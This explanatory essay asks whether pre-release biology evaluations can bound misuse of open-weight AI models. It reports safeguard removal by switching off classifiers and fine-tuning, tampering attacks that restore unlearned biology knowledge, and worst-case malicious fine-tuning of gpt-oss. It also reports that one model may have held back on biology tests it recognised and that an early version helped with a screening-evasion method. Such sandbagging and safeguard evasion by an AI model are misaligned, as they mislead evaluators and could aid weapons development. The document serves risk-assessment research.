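# Can biology tests at release limit what an open-weight AI model can later be used for?

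## Open weights and the biology tests run before release

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Some companies release both kinds. For example, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra is closed, while its gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is open.

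Developers commonly test a model before release to see how much it could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. This test is nearly the last precaution a developer can take with an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps running it and can still change or withdraw it after release.

### Why an open release is final

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) name wider research and less concentrated power as benefits of publishing weights. They cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system near the frontier. But publishing weights also removes most of the ways a developer normally manages risk.

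A closed model usually has two levels of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse hazardous requests, which changes the weights themselves. The developer also adds protections outside the weights, including account checks, monitoring for misuse, and classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A developer can publish classifiers alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user who runs the model on their own machine can trivially switch the classifiers off.

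Trained refusals take somewhat more work to remove. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on new examples, can undo them, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Casper and colleagues conclude that anti-tampering methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning laborious. Britain's AI Security Institute is a little more guarded in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), saying that fine-tuning can often strip such protections with little effort, but that the effort needed varies and is not always clear.

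Open weights are also hard to recall. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. The company could make the model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but nobody has a reliable way to reach the copies already made. Nobody sees what the owners of those copies do with them either, so a developer may never learn that a fix was needed. Even CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report that argues against treating "open" and "closed" as the only two choices, concedes that nobody can contain an advanced model after its weights are released.

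This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind the leading closed models. The gap was less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Biology results for a closed flagship are therefore a fair indication of what open-weight models may soon be able to do.

### The kinds of test

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed over 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work, and that 322 remained after review, editing and trials on non-experts. About two thirds of these include an image. Each question presents a laboratory scenario followed by four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks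 every true statement and no false ones. A blind guess therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct when there are four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance when there are ten.

That explains why the human scores look so poor. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, while OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8% in 2025, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post on the benchmark. SecureBio has since built companion tests on human pathogens, molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. All these tests measure knowledge and reasoning. VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a newer model's VCT score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

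Multiple-choice questions have a weakness because the right answer is on the page. In open-ended troubleshooting, the model receives a laboratory procedure containing an error, along with the failed result, and must explain what went wrong with no options to choose from. OpenAI uses two such tests. ProtocolQA Open-Ended covers well-known published procedures. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, altered any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. A model cannot have memorised these from the internet. They also draw on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down.

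Long-form tests demand still more of the model, which must write out an entire plan or analysis. Graders mark it point by point against a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains. Anthropic used long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, to assess its Claude Mythos Preview model. A short reference page, *SecureBio*, classes these as agent tasks, so the line between long-form and agent tasks is not sharp.

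In a full agent task, the model works through many steps and can use software. SecureBio's ReproBAIT requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. Advanced Screening Evasion tests whether an agent can get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The newest tests are closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights one by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless stand-in organisms, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data, without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be worrying.

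Trials in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model come closest to testing the real concern, but they are slow and expensive, and most release decisions rely on benchmarks. Benchmarks are less realistic, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that public ones were the only biology tests whose results an outsider could clearly interpret, since they usually come with example questions.

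### From a score to a threshold

A score of 48% is meaningful only in comparison with what a competent person would get, so test designers give experts the same questions and record their scores as a baseline. OpenAI uses this baseline to set what it calls an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. For virology troubleshooting, the 78th percentile score among 36 experts was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

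OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the capability levels that these thresholds represent. A model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline for "counterfactual" is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The next level, "Critical", applies if a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment. A closed model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a new deployment and therefore require a fresh assessment.

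The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, show how the scheme works in practice.

| Test for the High level | Human baseline | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio's questions) | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
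| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Consensus of experts | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 experts with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column accounts for refusals, which make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the score on that test. SecureBio excludes refused questions. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI's figures correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, so SecureBio's rule would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The model passes the 80% threshold with either correction but falls well short without one.

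GPT-6 Astra cleared three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High to be cautious. The company thinks two of the tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to tell them apart, and says laboratory trials with people might still change the conclusion. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had also cleared three of the four and reached the same conclusion.

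OpenAI defines High by what a novice could do with help, but its thresholds measure this indirectly, by comparing the model with experts on written questions. OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for a would-be attacker and that these questions test for it. The thresholds for Critical are even less firm. OpenAI set them for three new prediction tasks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them was difficult. GPT-6 Astra passed none of OpenAI's four current Critical tests.

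### One model, with and without its safeguards

Every score so far depends on which version of the model was tested. An as-shipped test uses the version that users will receive, including its refusals. A helpful-only variant, which SecureBio and OpenAI also call "railfree", complies with requests that the released model would refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several such versions of a single model and is among the clearest published accounts of current practice.

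SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. All the versions used the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) but had different safeguards. The versions behaved as follows on Advanced Screening Evasion.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusals trained into the model | Classifiers around the model | Requests refused |
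|---|---|---|---|
| Production versions | Yes | On | 100% |
| Classifiers off, early version | Yes | Off | 2% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Railfree | No | Off | 0% |

The 2% figure was a surprise because earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this test, even with the classifiers off. In some cases the early version replaced the hazardous input with a harmless one and then helped with the method. SecureBio observed that a user might still apply that method to something dangerous. OpenAI supplied the updated version after hearing of the problem. Users of the finished product would not have encountered the gap in refusals with either version, because the production classifiers blocked the whole task.

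The safeguards changed what the model would answer but left its knowledge of virology about the same. The model's railfree version scored 69.8% on the same screening test, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version, and reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published tools' performance on ReproBAIT, depending on the task. On VCT, the early version with classifiers off scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. All four versions that SecureBio plotted scored between roughly 59% and 62% on VCT once SecureBio excluded refusals.

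For a closed model, both sets of numbers are useful. The 100% refusal rate describes the service the public gets, and the railfree scores show what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The refusal rate is much less useful for an open-weight model, because people who download the weights don't have to run the classifiers. Even in the developer's best case, they start in the third row of the table, and some fine-tuning moves them towards the fourth. If these had been open weights, 69.8% would have been the figure to worry about, and a flaw like the one in the early version would have stayed in every copy if it had been found a week after release instead of two weeks before.

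A railfree test also has limits. Turner reports that OpenAI also invited two specialists in pandemic science to probe a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra for ideas about new biological threats, using minimal and open-ended prompts, and that they judged it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel. That is somewhat reassuring, but the model also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being evaluated, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that it may be holding back on the biology tests. A poor result could then reflect how the model behaves under test as well as its ability.

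An outsider might do more than remove refusals. OpenAI says its testing should match the access people will have, and should include fine-tuning if the weights will be public. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this for gpt-oss before release, by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology.

### What others can add later

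Even if a developer removes a model's refusals and trains it for worst-case misuse before testing, the results only show what the model could do at that time. Later users can alter the model or add to it, and five kinds of addition matter most.

- Retrieval supplies the model with documents or search results while it answers, so that it need not have learned the facts in training.
- Tools are programs or instruments that the model can operate, such as a code interpreter or specialised software for biology.
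- A scaffold is software around the model that lets it plan, call tools and work through a long task in many steps.
- Distillation trains the model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- A successor fine-tune is a new version that somebody makes by training the published weights further, perhaps on data that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

None of these requires the developer's permission, and all of them can improve while the published weights stay the same. A biology test, however, is run once, with the tools and skills testers have at the time. The question is whether its result can limit what the same weights will help someone do later, after others have added to them, and if so, for which additions and for how long.

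## What it would take for a release test to set an upper limit

The best score testers get from a model can support three claims, which are easy to confuse because all three use the same number.

- A lower bound is the claim that the model can do at least this well.
- An estimated ceiling is the most that testers managed to get out of the model, offered as a guess at the most anyone could get.
- A true upper bound is the claim that nobody will get more, at least within stated limits of time and money.

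A test score sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the DNA-screening test, but somebody with a better method might get it to 80%. Harder testing makes an estimated ceiling more believable, but the result is still a lower bound, only a higher one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

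Developers have begun to face this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. After extensive evaluations, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible".

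Barnett and Thiergart allow for one way to get an upper bound on misuse. Testers need to find only as much of a model's full potential as human attackers could. If the testers are reliably better at this than the attackers, their best score is a limit on what the attackers will get. So a developer needs some reason to think its testers will outdo people who have the same weights and much more time.

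### The claims in symbols

Let w be a set of published weights, and let a be an addition, or combination of additions, used with them. M(w, a) is the score that w gets on a chosen biology test when used with a. A(t, b) is the set of all additions available at time t to someone with budget b, which covers skill and working time as well as money.

An as-shipped test measures only M(w, a₀), where a₀ is the model's default set-up. In worst-case testing, the developer tries a list of additions and reports the highest M(w, a) on the list. The safety claim is that M(w, a) stays below a danger threshold for every a in A(t, b), a larger set than the developer's list, on every date t when someone might still use the weights.

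If attackers can do everything the testers did, these quantities have a fixed order:

as-shipped score ≤ best score the testers found ≤ best score anyone with budget b can get at time t

The testers' score can exceed the attackers' best score only if the testers have something the attackers lack, such as private training data or more money.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code, asks developers of the most advanced models to consider the system architecture, other software and computing power that people could foreseeably use with a model. That is a sensible way to choose what to test, but A(t, b) also includes additions that nobody foresaw.

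A(t, b) tends to grow. Copies of published tools, datasets and scaffolds usually stay in circulation as new ones appear, and falling prices bring in additions that used to cost too much. The set can also lose members if a company withdraws a tool it hosts or charges more for it. If the set only gains members, the best score in it cannot fall, but it may stay the same, because most new additions will be useless for biology or no better than the old ones.

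An example with invented numbers shows how this can undo a sound test. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 points out of 100. As shipped, the model scores only 22, mostly because it refuses to answer. The developer spends $1 million removing the refusals, training the model further on biology and giving it a search tool, which raises the score to 52. It then releases the weights with a safety margin of 8 points.

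| Time | Best score on a budget of $1,000 | Best score on a budget of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 46 | 52 |
| Month 8: somebody publishes a better scaffold for free | 51 | 57 |
| Month 14: new biology training data becomes available | 51 | 61 |
| Month 15: somebody publishes a derivative trained on that data | 61 | 61 |

The developer's answer of 52 was correct at the time. The scaffold later added 5 points and the new data added 4, and the margin could have absorbed either increase but not both. The attacker with $1,000 gained nothing from the new data until somebody else paid for the training, and then went from 51 to 61 with one download. A developer that had run only the as-shipped test would have believed that its margin was 38 points. In practice, the gains from separate additions seldom sum so exactly. A scaffold with its own search function may make a separate search tool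 redundant, while a better-informed model may use both more effectively.

### From "passed at release" to "safe after release"

A model passes when the testers' best score is below the threshold by some margin. To conclude that the weights will stay safe after release, the developer has to accept four more premises:

1. The testers elicited well, so that their best score is close to the true maximum on release day.
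2. The developer knows the attacker's budget.
3. Later additions will raise the score by less than the margin.
4. The benchmark tracks the danger, so that a model below the threshold cannot give a dangerous amount of help.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. If any one of them is false, the model can pass and still be unsafe.

### Whether testers can find the most a model can do

A result from cybersecurity gives good reason to doubt the first premise. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The weights had not changed, so the original 5% was far below what the model could do.

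A defender of release tests can reply that testers have learned from such cases and now build scaffolds themselves. Barnett and Thiergart think newer models may depend less on scaffolds because developers train them directly for long tasks, though they call this very uncertain. Testers can also modify the model itself, which researchers call tampering.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined how much tampering reveals about a model's capabilities. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", or training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models. All had been trained to forget the material in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge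 that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six changed the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or disturbing its internal signals. The results for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods were as follows.

| Model | WMDP-Bio score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
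|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Before the attacks, the unlearned models scored close to the 25% or so expected from guessing, and prompts changed their scores little. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost score within 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step added more than 25 points. The model in the last row resisted the attacks well, but it also struggled to write fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value.

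Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering with a model can help testers anticipate the risk from prompt attacks they have not thought of. On each model, they compared the more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning with the most successful of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a private attack that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

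Some kinds of tampering also predicted which models would be vulnerable. These were mostly milder kinds, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, whereas fine-tuning on biology papers was a more powerful attack. Adding tampering results to those from other prompt attacks improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The relationship was weaker for the institute's private attack, which is worrying because the method is meant to anticipate unfamiliar attacks, and the five public prompt attacks already succeeded against much the same models.

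Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite this study for the claim that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what people could extract from open weights, but the study does not show that. Che and colleagues claim only "conservative estimates", and even those have exceptions. The private attack beat fine-tuning on five models. On the original Llama, the only unaltered model in the table, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%, so the tampering result was not an upper limit.

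The comparison is also narrower than the claim. It compares brief fine-tuning with prompts, but someone with open weights can fine-tune for longer, on better data, and then add search and a scaffold. The researchers also knew that the model had scored 70% before unlearning, whereas a developer testing a new frontier model has no earlier score to compare with. After their best tampering attack, the version made with Random Misdirection for Unlearning scored only 57%. Either the training had destroyed some knowledge or the attacks had failed to find it, and the researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

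Testing more kinds of tampering would help, but testers can't try them all. Casper and colleagues point out that even ordinary fine-tuning attacks vary in their data, learning rate and number of steps, and that a safeguard that survives one kind of tampering can fail against another. Most research has been on fine-tuning, with less on merging models, compressing them or deleting weights. The remaining question, which OpenAI raised in its study of gpt-oss, is how much capability stronger elicitation could add and how easily someone could do it after release.

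Tampering tests therefore estimate the ceiling much better than prompts do, and they are nearly indispensable for open weights. The first premise is most plausible on release day, when a developer with a large budget has probably done more than any attacker yet could. Barnett and Thiergart warn that publishing the weights puts attackers in essentially the same position as the evaluators, so the developer should not expect to keep that lead.

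### How much an attacker can spend

The second premise requires the developer to say who the attacker is, and many do not. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve frontier developers and found that their descriptions ranged from "terrorists" to "low to medium resourced actors". Three did not describe an attacker at all. The company Magic gave one of the few precise descriptions. For cyberattacks, it specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published nothing of this kind.

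Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Technical skill matters most directly for A(t, b), because each tier makes a different kind of addition possible.

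| Technical tier | What the attacker can do | Additions this opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Write prompts for existing services | Better prompts |
| Intermediate | Run their own copy of a model | A copy without outside classifiers, or someone else's derivative |
| Advanced | Build software around a model | Retrieval, tools and scaffolds |
| Expert | Change the weights | Fine-tuning and other tampering |
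| Pioneer | Invent new methods | Additions that no tester has seen |

A test of the model as shipped might be a fair guide to the first row but would badly underestimate the fourth. Zhang therefore recommends that developers first choose an attacker, then match the testing to the attacker's skill and budget.

One of Zhang's worked profiles describes a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, one to six months to work and less than $1,000. Zhang suggests that this person would gain little from a model that supplies facts and more from one that helps with planning, so testers should favour planning tasks over knowledge questions. The profile puts the person in the Intermediate tier, but it describes someone with little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which sounds more like Basic. The difference would hardly matter with a closed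 model, but with an open-weight model it determines whether the person can run a copy without safeguards.

The budget also determines how many attempts a test should count. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give about a 23% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. Someone who makes a hundred attempts still needs a way to recognise the right answer, which in biology may be the harder part. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on cyber tasks in which success rates rose with the computation used to run the model, so tests on small budgets had underestimated what attackers could do.

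One objection is that nobody knows the budget of a future attacker. The historical record is only a rough guide. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its chemical weapons programme. A developer that planned for the typical plot would have missed Aum Shinrikyo, the most important case.

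The developer can answer that it doesn't have to cover everyone. It can claim safety only up to a stated budget. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that very capable groups may also have little use for a model, since they might find it easier to pursue their goals directly. They add that this would change if the model offered such groups new abilities or large savings.

This answer works better for closed models. Tse and colleagues observe that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from open weights and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Removing safeguards is cheap. Casper and colleagues think that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning might cost only tens of dollars. Making a model substantially better at biology costs far more. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million, but only one group has to spend that money. A developer who claims that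 a model is safe against an attacker with $1,000 is therefore also assuming that nobody with $1 million will publish a more dangerous version.

### Safety margins and later additions

Developers can allow for later additions by requiring a score well below the threshold. Che and colleagues compare this to construction, where engineers design a building to bear several times the load they expect. The comparison is useful, but engineers know roughly what loads to expect and measure load and strength in the same units, while developers don't know what scaffold will appear next year, and 8 points on a virology test do not correspond to any fixed amount of danger.

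The third premise needs an estimate of how fast scores rise after release. The jump from 5% to 71% suggests that almost no practical margin would be enough, but it happened in a field where the right software can perform much of the task. Tests of biological knowledge may leave less room for such gains, since a scaffold alone cannot supply a fact the model never learned, although retrieval can. Barnett and Thiergart also note that with an unchanged model, scores on many benchmarks rise steadily rather than suddenly. A developer could plan for steady improvement, perhaps by expressing it as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount.

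A developer could also base the margin on its past errors, which is crude but better than choosing a round number. Under the European code, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers should take account of gaps or limitations in their earlier evaluations. If scores for a company's last three models rose by 4, 6 and 11 points in the year after release, a margin of 8 would have been enough for two of them.

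Published safety frameworks seldom go into this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer only 25% for explaining how it allows for improvements made after training. The developer mentions a "safety buffer" but does not explain which enhancements it considered or how it forecast them. It says it may test more often, or change its alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. This is reasonable for a closed model, but for an open-weight model the alert would come too late.

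Barnett and Thiergart worry that buffers may fail. A buffer works only if a model shows weaker warning signs before it shows a dangerous ability. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or a single improvement in elicitation may produce both at once.

A fixed margin can therefore justify a promise about a limited period after release, if the developer has good evidence about how quickly additions improve. It cannot justify an open-ended promise unless the gains from additions eventually level off below the threshold. Since released weights can be used indefinitely, the developer should at least state the period its margin was meant to cover.

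### Whether the benchmark tracks the danger

Even a perfect upper bound would apply only to a test score. The fourth premise connects that score to harm, and researchers usually have to rely on indirect measures because they cannot publish a test made of dangerous instructions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), for example, estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying how often it answers dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones. On this measure, removing safeguards made a bigger difference for larger models in both families tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But the paper notes that the measure would overstate the danger if models were worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

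Che and colleagues provide more direct evidence that scores on one biology test only partly predict scores on another. They ran their 65 models on both WMDP-Bio and a separate test from the UK AI Security Institute. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.64, so one test accounted for about 41% of the variation in the other. After they allowed for that overlap, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio did little to predict performance on the institute's test. They conclude that tampering can show how a model will respond to new attacks, but not necessarily how it will perform on new tasks.

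This may be an unusually hard case, because the models had gone through training aimed at WMDP-Bio's subject matter, which could have made the two scores diverge. A defender of benchmarks can also argue that a test only has to measure something an attacker needs, even if it does not measure danger exactly. If the work requires troubleshooting failed experiments, a model that cannot troubleshoot will not provide that skill to a novice, however well it does at other tasks.

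That argument is sound for an attacker who lacks the skill in question, but not for one who already has it. Attackers in Zhang's "Skilled" tier of prior knowledge, for example, can carry out the work and troubleshoot it independently. A low troubleshooting score would be very weak evidence about how much the model could help them with planning.

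## Worst-case fine-tuning before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI simulated an attacker by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology. It measured how capable the model became and kept that version private. Earlier open-weight releases had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the model as released.

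OpenAI calls its method malicious fine-tuning. It concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High level for biology, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The reliability of that conclusion depends on which attacker OpenAI imitated and how well.

### The attacker OpenAI imitated

OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialised biology data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. It also assumed that the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which makes sense because anyone who could would gain little from the release.

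Money alone may not separate the two kinds of attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker would still need the data, the staff and the money for failed attempts, so the condition is mostly about expertise.

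OpenAI imitated this attacker using its own best training methods. Few outsiders in 2025 could have matched them, and OpenAI notes that a novice would probably have struggled to assemble some of the datasets. The test therefore comes closer to an upper limit on what outsiders could have done with the model.

The advantage may not last. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls the engineering skill needed for fine-tuning "a fragile barrier", since AI companies are trying to build models that have it. An attacker with a capable AI agent needs less skill, which leaves cost as the main obstacle. The attacker OpenAI described in 2025 was a rare specialist, but many more people could fit that description within a few years.

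### How OpenAI trained the worst-case version

OpenAI trained a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, is scored on each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model had already had a lot of this training, so OpenAI expected it to improve at particular skills but not to become much more capable in general.

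In one part of the training, OpenAI made a helpful-only variant by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The rest of the training aimed to make the model more skilled. The released gpt-oss could already use a web browser, but OpenAI trained it to browse better by alternating between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raises biology scores substantially. The company also trained the model on public biology question sets and on its own sets, one of which it made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

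In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI therefore built a synthetic dataset by having o3 put errors into existing procedures, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

A model with a browser can cheat by looking up the test answers. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain them. On some tests, it also used a classifier to flag suspicious searches and had people review them.

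### How the trained model scored

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. It compared the trained model with a helpful-only version of o3, its strongest closed model rated below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
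| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' consensus, 63% for the 80th-percentile expert | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

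The released gpt-oss scored 0% on the first test, the only one that asks openly about biological threats, because it always refused. After its refusals were removed and it received the extra training, it beat the experts. Testing only the released version would therefore have missed what the model could do after fine-tuning.

In the second row, the trained model scored higher than most individual experts but lower than the experts collectively, so it could pass or fail depending on which baseline OpenAI chose. Its one-point lead over o3 means very little, because the model card, which used a slightly different checkpoint, puts o3 first on the same test.

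Every model scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. Yet every model beat the human average of 40% on an older multiple-choice virology test, according to the model card. The format may explain part of this difference, since a model that can recognise the right explanation in a list may not be able to produce it unaided.

SecureBio ran four more tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
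- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about common laboratory methods.
- VCT, the virology test, had to be cut to the 101 questions without images, because gpt-oss cannot process pictures. Experts average about 22% on the full version.
- World-class Biology has 70 open questions that only a small number of specialists could answer, which graders mark against a rubric.

The trained gpt-oss averaged about the same score as o3 across the four short-question tests, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the models agent tasks and long design tasks, and had people probe them by hand. According to OpenAI, the trained model fell short of o3 in "overall reliability and depth" in these additional tests.

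Gpt-oss's closeness to o3 was more reassuring in August 2025 than an open-weight model's closeness to the best closed model would be today. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, although it was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High. By April 2026, SecureBio had found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its question-and-answer tests. An open-weight model within a few points of the best closed model would now be far more capable than gpt-oss was.

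OpenAI also checked whether an attacker could get better answers just by running the model more. It had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer. This did not improve the score on the tacit-knowledge test.

Voting helps only with some kinds of mistake. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time, the most common of a hundred answers will almost certainly be right. If it picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, voting makes it wrong almost every time. An unchanged score suggests either that the model gave much the same answer at each attempt or that voting corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

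Repeated attempts matter more in cybersecurity, where a program can confirm that an attack worked. OpenAI estimated that 367 attempts would raise the model's success rate on professional-level challenges to 75%.

### Where the gains came from

The trained model's scores could have risen because it stopped refusing, had better access to the web, or became better at biology. OpenAI says in its biology results that the improvement came partly from removing refusals and partly from increased capability. In the cybersecurity section, it says more specifically that most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool.

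The effect of refusals is the easiest to isolate. The released model refused often on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, Gryphon Free Response. The other three consist of harmless questions, so any large gains there must have come from browsing or skill. OpenAI also shows results for a version with its refusals removed but without further training in biology.

Browsing and skill are harder to separate, because the model learned both in a single training run. Even the gain from browsing came partly from what is on the web and partly from the model learning to search it well.

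The procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not online, so a browser should help less on this test. The trained model clearly beat the open-weight rivals on it, but so did the original gpt-oss. Most of that lead seems to have existed before the malicious training. OpenAI also built a dataset specifically to improve the model's performance on ProtocolQA, but the model still fell short of the experts. Both results suggest that the training added fairly little new skill.

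An attacker might not need the seven-figure budget. If removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the gains, an attacker could get most of them for far less than a million dollars, because the expensive part of OpenAI's recipe added the least.

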